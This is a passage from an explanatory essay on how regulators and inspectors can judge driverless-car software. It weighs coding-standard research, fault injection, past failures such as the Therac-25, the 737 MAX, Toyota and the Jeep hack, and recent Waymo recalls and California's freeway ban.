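
Refusing a command is also harder without a driver. openpilot can hand control back to a person, but a driverless car has to bring itself to a safe stop, which may take several seconds of steering through traffic. The fallback therefore needs its own working sensors, brakes and power. An inspector should check whether the fault that triggers the fallback could also disable it.

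Even a checker's track record takes some interpretation. When the checker allows a command, engineers can see from what happens next whether it was right. But making the car brake changes what happens next, and Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and their answer depends on how well the simulation predicts other road users' behavior.

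In the case that opened this discussion, the inspector found that no independent component could override the driving network. That finding probably matters more than any complaint about programming languages or coding rules, because it means that no other part of the system can stop a network error from affecting how the car drives.

### When correct code drives badly

The code of a neural network is fairly simple and mostly matrix multiplication. How the network drives depends on the numbers it learned in training. McGuire says that showing the multiplication is correct "proves absolutely nothing about the correctness of your trajectory calculation". A network can run on a certified operating system, finish every task on time and have no memory errors, and still classify a child in a costume as a bush.

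Some faults that would matter greatly in ordinary code may matter little in a neural network. McGuire says that a person can flip bits in a simple network's stored numbers for a long time before noticing any difference in behavior. He divides systems into three types by how well engineers can identify their faults. In the simplest, engineers know every possible fault and what it would do. In more complex systems, they know only some of the faults. In a learned driving system, they can't specify what counts as a fault, because no single number in the network is right or wrong.

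Inspectors can instead examine how the company made the network. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover how a company collected and prepared its data, how it trained the model and how the model performed in real and simulated trials. An inspector might ask how many training scenes contain wheelchairs or emergency vehicles, who checked the labels and whether any test scenes were also in the training data. McGuire suggests starting with the standards that other industries already have for the data that configure industrial controllers.

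Inspection can reveal gaps that would take years to show up in a crash record. If a company trained its model only in warm cities, an inspector can predict trouble with snow before the first winter. But plenty of snow in the training data doesn't show that the model learned to handle it, so the company still has to test how it drives. Much of the inspection of a learned model therefore consists of statistics about its behavior, and rare events are as hard to assess from these as from the crash record.

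### Whether broken rules predict faults

Two studies at a Dutch electronics company tested whether code that breaks MISRA rules contains more faults. For *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen examined about 91,000 lines of C in the driver software for a small card that let phones receive television. The developers hadn't followed any coding standard, so the violations were still there to study. Boogerd and Moonen followed each violation through 214 versions of the software and recorded whether programmers later changed that line to fix a bug.

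Programmers changed about 17% of all lines to fix a bug at some point, so a rule is a useful warning only if more than 17% of its violations are on those lines. Of the 72 rules that the developers had broken, nine had a significantly higher rate by the study's test. For 29 rules, no violations were on lines that programmers changed to fix a bug. When Boogerd and Moonen grouped the rules, only 3% to 7% of the violations in each group were on such lines, a lower rate than picking lines at random would give.

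Even the count of nine seems too high. Developers had broken four of those rules only twice each, and for each rule, one of the two violations was on a line that a fix later changed. Two lines picked at random would include at least one line changed by a fix 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²).

Correcting violations can also introduce faults. Boogerd and Moonen cite an older study's estimate that each correction has a 15% chance of doing so. If programmers rewrite 100 lines to satisfy a rule and only five of those lines were faulty, they might remove five faults and add 15. On that estimate, enforcing 61 of the 72 rules would have made this software worse.

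In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), Boogerd and Moonen repeated their earlier study on a larger and more mature television component. They found violations on 30% of its lines, and one rule accounted for 83% of the violations. Releases and files with more violations had no more faults overall. Ten rules did predict where faults were, but hardly any of them had done so in the earlier study. Three of the ten concerned conversions between number types, which the component's architect had already linked to known faults.

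This is fairly good evidence that an inspector shouldn't judge software by its total number of violations, but much weaker evidence against the rules themselves. Both projects used the 2004 edition, and neither involved cars. The method counts only bugs that programmers found and fixed within about a year, while a safety rule may exist to prevent a fault that appears once in a thousand years of driving. Following a rule from the start also avoids the risk of rewriting code that works. The results do support the warning by Zinovyeva and colleagues that AI-written code isn't better merely because it breaks fewer rules.

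### Whether the programming language matters

The best-known study of programming languages and bugs gives little support to the complaint about Python. In 2014 Ray and co-authors collected 729 open-source projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million recorded changes. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug" or "fix". They then compared languages after adjusting for each project's size, age, number of developers and number of changes.

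In the 2017 version of the study, the coefficients were 0.08 for Python, 0.11 for C and 0.18 for C++. These are on a log scale, so they correspond to about 8%, 12% and 20% more bug fixes than average (e^0.08 is about 1.08). If anything, Python's figure was slightly better than those for C and C++, which safety engineers usually prefer.

Even these small differences may not be real. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the data, asked independent developers to check the labels, and estimated that 36% of the changes labeled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. Ray and co-authors had linked 11 languages to unusually high or low numbers of bugs. After the corrections, only four of those links remained, and Berger and colleagues call their effects "exceedingly small".

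Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that the reanalysis had largely confirmed their results and that its correction for testing many languages at once was too strict. The argument continued in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019). Who was right hardly matters to a regulator, because both sides agree that the effect is small and might not exist.

Language has a clearer effect on which kinds of bugs occur. In the original study, memory errors made up about 5% of bugs and were more common in languages such as C, where programmers manage memory themselves. Berger and colleagues couldn't repeat that part because some of the code was missing, but they find the link understandable, since such errors require particular language features. The original study didn't measure whether programs finish on time, and the risk of finishing late is the main reason to keep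 Python out of a braking loop. An inspector should ask what happens when the Python code is late or stops, rather than assume it contains more mistakes.

These studies measured how well violations and programming languages predict bug fixes, and none of them counted crashes. Most bug fixes have nothing to do with safety. A regulator who treats a poor inspection report as proof of a high crash rate goes well beyond this evidence.

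### Breaking a stack on purpose

Engineers can make parts fail and watch what the car does, a method called fault injection. They might freeze a camera image, delay a command or feed the planner a false distance. This shows how a fault affects driving, which reading the code can't do. comma says it added some of the panda's limits after such tests.

Such experiments need a realistic simulation, because freezing a camera in traffic would be dangerous. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* describes one built around openpilot, using simulated camera data. At the time, openpilot's safety mechanisms included a module that warned the driver in an emergency. Such a warning may be a reasonable response in a supervised car, but in an empty taxi nobody could act on it.

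Researchers have also looked for ordinary traffic situations that make parts of openpilot fail without any injected fault. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) concerns errors that arise when software combines data from several sensors. The tests stayed within conditions that openpilot is meant to handle, and its forward-collision warning was on throughout, but none of the errors triggered it. The warning most likely relied on some of the same mistaken data, in which case it was not an independent check.

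*A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) tested openpilot in 48 simulated car-following scenarios, running each ten times. From the same starting position and speed, openpilot sometimes followed the car ahead safely and sometimes hit it. A crash in these tests isn't necessarily a defect, because openpilot isn't designed for emergency collision avoidance, and the simulator may have caused some of the variation. But when results vary between runs, passing a test once proves little. A car that fails a scenario one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰).

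Assessors can't calculate a crash rate from simulated failures alone, because they would need to know how often each fault occurs on real roads, and nobody knows that for a fault that hasn't happened yet. Simulating failures is most useful for testing a specific claim, such as that the car will stop safely if its main computer fails.

### O'Dowd and McGuire

Dan O'Dowd is the most prominent critic of Tesla's software. He founded Green Hills Software, which sells safety-certified software, and has written code for bombers and NASA control systems. He also runs the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving and attributes 60 deaths and 3,384 accidents to faulty code. In TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O’Dowd, Elon Musk’s least favourite billionaire*, he says Tesla has left known problems unfixed for years and tests unfinished software on ordinary drivers. He wants companies to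 build software correctly from the start, which he says his industry learned to do decades ago.

O'Dowd's company could gain if regulators demanded the kind of software it sells, which is a reason to check his evidence independently. His totals can't show how dangerous the software is, because he gives no mileage for them and they cover a supervised system. His tests of the car, in which he says it failed a California driving test four times, are more relevant to how it drives, though he chose them himself.

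O'Dowd doesn't reject every car that uses machine learning. He accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, citing their backup sensors and an independent analysis showing 80% fewer accidents. So even a leading advocate of rigorous code treats a good driverless record as evidence of safety. His position supports refusing a system that has poor engineering and no such record, which is an easier case than a system with poor engineering and a good record.

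McGuire calls the ISO 26262 standard "fundamentally wrong" for driverless cars because it assumes that a driver is present. He argues that people accept deaths on the road partly because they feel in control of their own cars, and that they will expect a driverless car to be far safer, as they do with trains and aircraft. Rating every hazard as uncontrollable would address part of this objection by raising the level of rigor, but it wouldn't address his other complaint, that even correct code no longer lets people predict how the car will behave. He proposes analyzing the whole system and using the stricter general standard, IEC 61508, until engineers agree on something better.

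McGuire was much too pessimistic about what companies could achieve without such a standard. In 2018 he said that they were testing the cars only because they didn't know how to analyze them, and that 2040 was a reasonable date for safe autonomous vehicles. He may still be right that nobody can fully verify the software, but Waymo's record since then shows that software can drive much more safely than people do without full verification. The record provides much less evidence about the rare faults he worried about, which will happen more often in total as companies put more cars on the road.

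## Failures that a good record had not revealed

Rare software faults have hurt people in machines that had worked well for a year or more. Some of the best-documented cases come from medicine and aviation, where investigators could examine both the machines' earlier record and their engineering.

### The Therac-25

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 Therac-25s, machines that treated tumors with electrons or X-rays. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the machines ran from 1983, apparently without incident, until one badly burned a patient in Georgia in June 1985. By January 1987 they had given six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

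A cancer center in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, in March 1986. A technician typed "x" for X-ray, quickly corrected it to "e" for electron and started the beam. The patient should have received 180 rads. Based on later simulations, he probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same technician made the same correction while treating another patient, who also died.

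The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the technician finished a correction within that time, one part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two matched. The technician had become faster with practice, so probably only some of the treatments in the first two years had tested this fault.

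An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software fault but had injured nobody, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week, and after the Tyler accidents a physicist there traced the blown fuses to the fault. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused code from its older machines in the Therac-25 but left out some of the hardware protection. The Therac-20's clean record reflected its circuits as well as its software, much as a supervised self-driving car's record partly reflects its human driver. A log of blown fuses would have been better evidence of the software's reliability than the absence of injuries.

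An inspector would have found many problems. One person had written the software over several years with very little documentation, and different parts of the program could change the same data without proper coordination. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion without justifying the number.

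Poor engineering caused harm here. Tyler's physicist and the technician learned to reproduce the fault at will and measured the overdose. But Leveson and Turner think the coding error mattered less than the decision to rely on software for safety, and warn that fixing one bug at a time does not make such a machine safe. After an earlier overdose in Ontario, AECL modified its machines and told hospitals that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. Three months later, one of the modified machines overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington.

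The Therac-25 case is also less typical than its fame suggests. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes about what the software should do, not from errors in the code. An inspector who read only the code would miss most of these mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash. FlightGlobal counted 231 in service just before the crash. If the number in service grew steadily and each plane made four flights a day, the fleet would have made roughly 240,000 flights by then. Just after the second crash, AirInsight (2019) tried to calm nervous flyers by reporting that 19,017 American departures in the first 11 months of 2018 had carried 2.8 million passengers with no "events".

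Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both planes had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

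A review of the design could have found this weakness, because a Boeing engineer had already asked about it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes a December 2015 email in which the engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. When another engineer asked about faulty sensor data that June, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting a week later decided that no redesign was necessary.

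Boeing relied on pilots as the backup if MCAS failed, but airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

The evidence that the design of MCAS contributed to both crashes is very strong, but it does not show that breaking engineering rules makes a product dangerous. After the first crash, Boeing reviewed how it had developed MCAS and found no violation of the rules. A draft review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reached the same conclusion. An inspector using a checklist might therefore have passed the plane, but would have had good reason to refuse it after asking what would happen if the sensor failed.

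Five weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 planes and that 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. Boeing said its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

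The second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate, when fewer than 400 of the planes had been delivered. If the fleet averaged half its final size over the 30 years, the FAA's figures implied only about a 2% chance of another crash so soon. The estimate was probably too low, though the crash could have been bad luck. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure similarly criticizes the estimate, citing the test pilot's slow response as a reason to doubt that 99% of crews would cope.

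### Toyota's throttle software

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry used electronics and software instead of a mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls engine power. Some owners later reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Congress asked for an investigation, and the federal government brought in NASA engineers.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) puts such reports at about one in 1.4 billion miles, a distance over which around 15 people die in crashes of all causes on American roads. Owners do not report every incident, so the true rate may have been higher. But NASA found no general rise in reports when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, and it did find a rise when the problem was in the news.

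NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path by which the software could open the throttle wide on its own. They added that failing to find proof of such a fault "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation was less careful when it announced the results in February 2011. Its secretary, Ray LaHood, said there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The government attributed the known cases to pedals that stuck or were trapped by floor mats, problems for which Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles.

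Michael Barr, a software engineer, reached a very different conclusion. Lawyers suing Toyota hired him to examine the code, as he explains in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), and his team had access to it for about 18 months. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list more than 80,000 violations of the MISRA C coding rules and over 11,000 global variables, data that any part of a program can change.

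Barr's findings about the design are more worrying than these totals. The software ran as 24 separate tasks, and an error in a single bit of memory could stop one of them. One task calculated the throttle setting and ran most of the safety responses, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open with those responses disabled. The component meant to catch stopped tasks could not detect most of them. When testers stopped the throttle task in a car set to cruise at 68 miles an hour, the car accelerated past 90, and no safety response acted for 30 seconds.

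Barr also argued that NASA had relied on false information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could correct errors, but he found that it couldn't. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of an important area of memory, but Barr calculated 94%. NASA had also not received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor.

The tests are good evidence that the safety design was inadequate, but they began after the task had stopped, so they could not show how often this happened on the road or whether it had happened in the crash at issue in the trial. Barr thought it more likely than not that it had, partly because he saw no sign of a trapped pedal or mechanical fault. He accepted that he could not identify the defect with certainty, and said restarting the car erased the evidence. An Oklahoma court ruled against Toyota in October 2013, as Dunn reported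 in *Toyota's killer firmware* (2013).

Philip Koopman, who also testified, said the number of global variables was enough to judge the software unsafe, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Research on code quality doesn't support a claim that strong, since Boogerd and Moonen found that the total number of rule violations predicted faults poorly. Barr's case rests on one task having too much responsibility and no reliable monitor, so it would have been nearly as strong with a tenth of the violations.

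So the claim that Toyota's software caused crashes is plausible but unproven. Two expert teams examined the same program and disagreed about whether it was dangerous, which suggests that inspection may not settle whether software is safe. Barr had more time and access to more of the code, but he was working for one side of a lawsuit.

### The Jeep hack and the argument from security

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the experiment, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection and changed the software on a chip that could send messages to the network connecting the car's engine, brakes and steering. They then cut the transmission's power to the wheels. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million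 vehicles and said it knew of no injuries or crashes caused by such an attack.

No hacker was known to have caused a crash in those vehicles, which would drive about 17 billion miles a year at 12,000 miles each. The rule of three would give 95% confidence that such crashes happened less than once in 5.6 billion miles, but it assumes that the danger stays the same from one mile to the next. The chance of an attack was close to zero until somebody worked out how to do it, and after that it depended on what the attacker wanted.

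Crash statistics measure how well a car handles ordinary traffic. An attacker looks for the situation the car handles worst and repeats it, perhaps in thousands of cars at once. A memory error that normal driving would trigger once in a billion miles adds almost no accident risk, but it could be a serious weakness if someone can trigger it by sending the right message. A long safe record is therefore a good reason to stop worrying about some coding faults only if outsiders can't trigger them.

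Inspection is much better suited to this problem. An inspector can ask which parts of the car accept messages from outside, whether the entertainment system can send commands to the brakes, and how the car checks that a software update came from the manufacturer. The company can also pay skilled people to attack the car. If they haven't broken in after a month, that is some evidence that the car is secure, though another team might succeed with a new method.

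The Jeep case proves that a weakness existed but does not show how much harm it would have done. The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver, so the case does not count only against driverless cars. If taxi passengers would otherwise travel in connected cars with similar weaknesses, a regulator should compare the two risks. A driverless fleet has some disadvantages in that comparison, because nobody inside can take over and every car may accept the same commands from the company.

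### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Waymo's cars had already driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver and had a very good injury record.

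Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its service and says they had worked well in smaller power outages. In a larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and so many requested confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and sent cars back to its depots in waves.

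A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer four questions a minute, or 40 in total. Delays are short when 35 questions arrive each minute, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, even though each car is behaving exactly as it did the day before. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes.

This common-cause failure barely affects an injury rate. A stopped taxi adds nothing to the count unless somebody hits it, and a person who is hurt because an ambulance arrives late does not appear in the taxi company's crash data. Stopping when unsure is usually safe for a single car, but when many cars do it on the same streets, they can block everyone else. A checker that judged each car's actions separately would have had no grounds to flag the stops.

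An inspector could have found the problem without reading the driving software, by asking how many cars might need help at once and how many people would be available to answer. Waymo's own account makes the link between the design and the delays fairly certain. It is less clear how much the taxis worsened the traffic, because Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and has an interest in doing so. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its failures.

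Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the cars' requests for human confirmation, but it also removes some checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. The next test may be an earthquake or a cellular network failure, and another 100 million ordinary miles would provide little evidence about how the cars would handle either.

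### What a fair count would need

All five cases are memorable because something went wrong. A badly documented machine that works for 20 years rarely becomes the subject of a famous paper, so a list like this can make poor engineering look like a better predictor of disaster than it is.

Carefully developed software fails too. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation software, written in Ada, a language designed for critical systems, had worked on Ariane 4. The inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions found that the new rocket's flight path produced a number too large for the space the program allowed for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

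To test whether inspection predicts disasters, researchers would have to choose a group of systems before anyone knew how they would perform, have inspectors grade them, and then count the disasters over similar amounts of use. Suppose 100 of 200 systems get bad grades, and ten of those later cause a disaster, compared with two of the other 100. A bad grade would then be valuable evidence, since it would mean five times the risk, but a regulator who rejected all 100 badly graded systems would have rejected 90 that did no serious harm. If nine of the well-graded systems had caused a disaster instead of two, the list of ten disasters among the badly graded systems would look just as alarming, but the grades would be almost useless.

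The inspectors must also work without knowing the outcome, because after a crash investigators know where to look, and nearly any large program contains something they can criticize. A Toyota engineer said under questioning that all car software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important.

Toyota's own cars might allow a small version of this study. Barr found that the cheaper 2005 Corolla had a memory check that the Camry lacked, and that the 2005 Prius was better than the Camry at detecting stopped tasks. If the Camry's weaknesses caused unintended acceleration, Camrys should have had more incidents per mile than similar cars with better protection. Researchers would have to allow for differences in drivers, pedals and floor mats, and for the effect of news coverage on complaints. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence than a count of rule violations in one model.

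### Whether the earlier records would have passed

Three of the records are simple enough to test with the rule of three. The Therac-25 figure assumes that each of Tyler's 500 patients had about 33 treatments, the number the first victim's prescription implies. A reasonable standard for the 737 MAX is the previous generation of 737s, which had 0.08 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing figures cited by The Points Guy.

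| Case | Clean record before the failure | Safety target | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 in Tyler | About 16,500 treatments | Wrong mode at most 4 times in a billion treatments, if AECL's figure was per treatment | 750 million treatments |
| Boeing 737 MAX | About 240,000 flights | No more fatal accidents than the previous 737 | 37.5 million flights |
| Vehicles in the Jeep recall | About 17 billion miles a year | No more deaths from hacking than human drivers have from all causes | 275 million miles |

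The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX would have failed a statistical test of safety by a wide margin. The MAX had made less than 1% of the flights it needed to pass. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who began 90% confident in the plane's safety would have been only about 90.2% confident after 240,000 safe flights. Both records looked strong only because nobody had calculated how little evidence of safety they provided, so neither case is a good example of a bad design with a strong record.

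The Jeep's record would have passed easily, and Toyota's would probably have passed a comparison with ordinary road deaths. Waymo's injury record passed before the outage and still does. A longer record would not have helped in the Jeep and Waymo cases, because it did not measure the danger. Toyota's case is different because even if a fault had caused every reported incident, it would have been too rare to notice among ordinary crashes.

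A driverless fleet with 200 million miles has far better evidence about common injuries than the 737 MAX ever had, but its evidence about the rarest disasters is similarly limited. Showing that a failure is a hundred times rarer than deaths caused by human drivers requires 27.5 billion miles, and Waymo's 271 million are only about 1% of that.

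## What regulators and courts do when the record is good and the software is faulted

Starting November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of a mistake they kept making. Waymo has the best published crash record in the industry, and it says the incidents behind the order involved no collisions or injuries.

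### California's freeway order

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the problem, which first appeared in Phoenix that April. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The company restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. They had failed to recognize the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

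The new software was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably and to slow down whenever the car might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 entries into construction zones had caused a collision or injury.

The entries resumed in the fall, and Rivers (2026) counts eight between October 1 and November 6 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's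 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo updated its software that same day to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The DMV's order took effect two days after that.

When the order became public on November 17, Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The intersection recall followed a collision in which something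 briefly hid the officer whose directions the car was following, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already fixed the intersection problem, but at the end of November it was still working on the freeway one.

### What the DMV judged

The DMV's public reasons are about how the cars behaved. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. He told KQED that the latest ones came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He did not fault the programming language, the neural networks or compliance with any engineering standard. The repair reading comes closest to these reasons of the three readings of the stack objection, because the dangerous behavior returned after Waymo had identified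 it, changed the software and gone back to the freeway.

The DMV also let Waymo keep most of its business. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the agency restricted but did not withdraw the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) notes that driverless trips continue on surface streets, and Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway trips, Waymo must prove that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports no timetable.

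Waymo's crash record was a weak defense here. Its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes covers only surface streets. The two freeway recalls cover 24 entries into construction zones, and the lack of collisions in them isn't very reassuring either. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, 24 without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 12%. The true upper limit is higher because the entries weren't independent. The cars often made the same mistake together, including seven on one day in May. Even a 5% chance per entry would be alarming on a road where people are working on foot.

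The order may cause more injuries than it prevents. Some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, and others will spend longer on surface streets, which generally have more crashes per mile than freeways. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes killing workers, and the DMV gave no rate for them or for Waymo in its statement. But waiting for enough collisions to settle the question would mean using construction workers as test subjects, and the restriction is easy to reverse.

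California has gone further against another company. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. According to InsideEVs, the DMV declared Cruise's vehicles unsafe for public operation and said the company had not at first disclosed all its video of the crash. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California Assembly Transportation Committee paper. Because the DMV gave both reasons together, it is unclear whether the crash alone would have been enough. But a regulator that relies on a company's own data has good reason to treat concealment more severely than a software fault.

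### The federal power over defects

Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 3,791 vehicles in the spring of 2026 because of an incident with one empty taxi. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi was on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20 when it detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. Its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. In May NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy, since the company had so far only restricted where and when its cars could drive.

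Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by then with far fewer injuries than human drivers. That record didn't matter under American vehicle law, which has carmakers certify their own vehicles. A company declares, without asking NHTSA for approval, that its cars meet federal standards for such things as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard covers the software that drives the car, so a company can put a driverless car on the road without any federal official examining that software.

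States can add their own requirements. In California, a company cannot deploy an autonomous vehicle until the DMV approves its application, and rules the state adopted in 2026 set stricter criteria for safety readiness, according to Sierra Daily News. In a state without such a permit, officials might not examine the software closely until they investigate an incident.

NHTSA's main power is over defects. Under a 1966 federal law, a company must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the law defines safety as protection from unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered General Motors truck wheels that had broken, often under heavy loads. It held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, and that "significant" meant only more than a trivial number. Under that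 test, unusually good brakes on the same trucks would not have been a defense.

Suppose a driverless fleet's software prevents 640 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, but a fault in it causes five crashes that a simple correction would prevent. Preventing the 640 crashes is an excellent reason to keep the cars on the road, but it doesn't make the risk from the fault reasonable. NHTSA can excuse a defect that has no real consequence for safety, but the law has no provision for offsetting a defect's harm with the lives a company has saved elsewhere.

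NHTSA can also act before anyone has been hurt. It stated in its 2016 guidance on automated driving that software posing an unreasonable risk is a defect. The Jeep recall had already taken place with no known injuries, after researchers demonstrated how an attacker could exploit a weakness. A fault in the stack can therefore be a defect if someone can explain how it would endanger people. Without that explanation, missing documents or a long list of broken coding rules would probably not be enough.

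A recall doesn't have to take cars off the road. Waymo owns its cars and can often fix their software remotely. After the school-bus recall, the cars kept driving while NHTSA examined whether the fix had worked. This suits a fleet with a good record, because the company fixes the fault and the public keeps the benefit. It works badly if the company can't find the cause. The realistic choice then is to restrict where and in what conditions the cars drive, as Waymo did with floods and freeways.

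### The letter to comma.ai

In 2016 comma.ai, the company that later released openpilot, planned to sell a $999 device called the comma one, which would steer, accelerate and brake certain cars under a driver's supervision. On October 27 NHTSA sent the company a special order, a legally binding demand for information. The agency asked how owners would install the device, what it did, under what conditions it worked and how comma had tested it. It was concerned that drivers would rely on the device too much, regardless of its instructions. comma had two weeks to reply or face fines of up to $21,000 a day.

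George Hotz, comma's founder, cancelled the product the next day and said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, the company published its software as openpilot, free for anyone to use.

NHTSA had asked Hotz for evidence about a product with no record on customers' cars. It had not inspected his unconventional code, found a defect or prohibited the sale. Hotz never supplied the evidence, so the episode doesn't show what would have satisfied the agency. It does show how much the burden of proof matters to a small company. NHTSA would have needed evidence to order a recall, but it needed only a reasonable concern to ask questions, and those questions led Hotz to cancel the product.

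### Europe's exemption for new technology

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A carmaker applies to one EU country's authority, which tests the vehicle against detailed regulations, and the approval holds across the EU. This gives officials more chance to examine the software stack, but detailed regulations can also forbid something nobody had thought of when officials wrote them.

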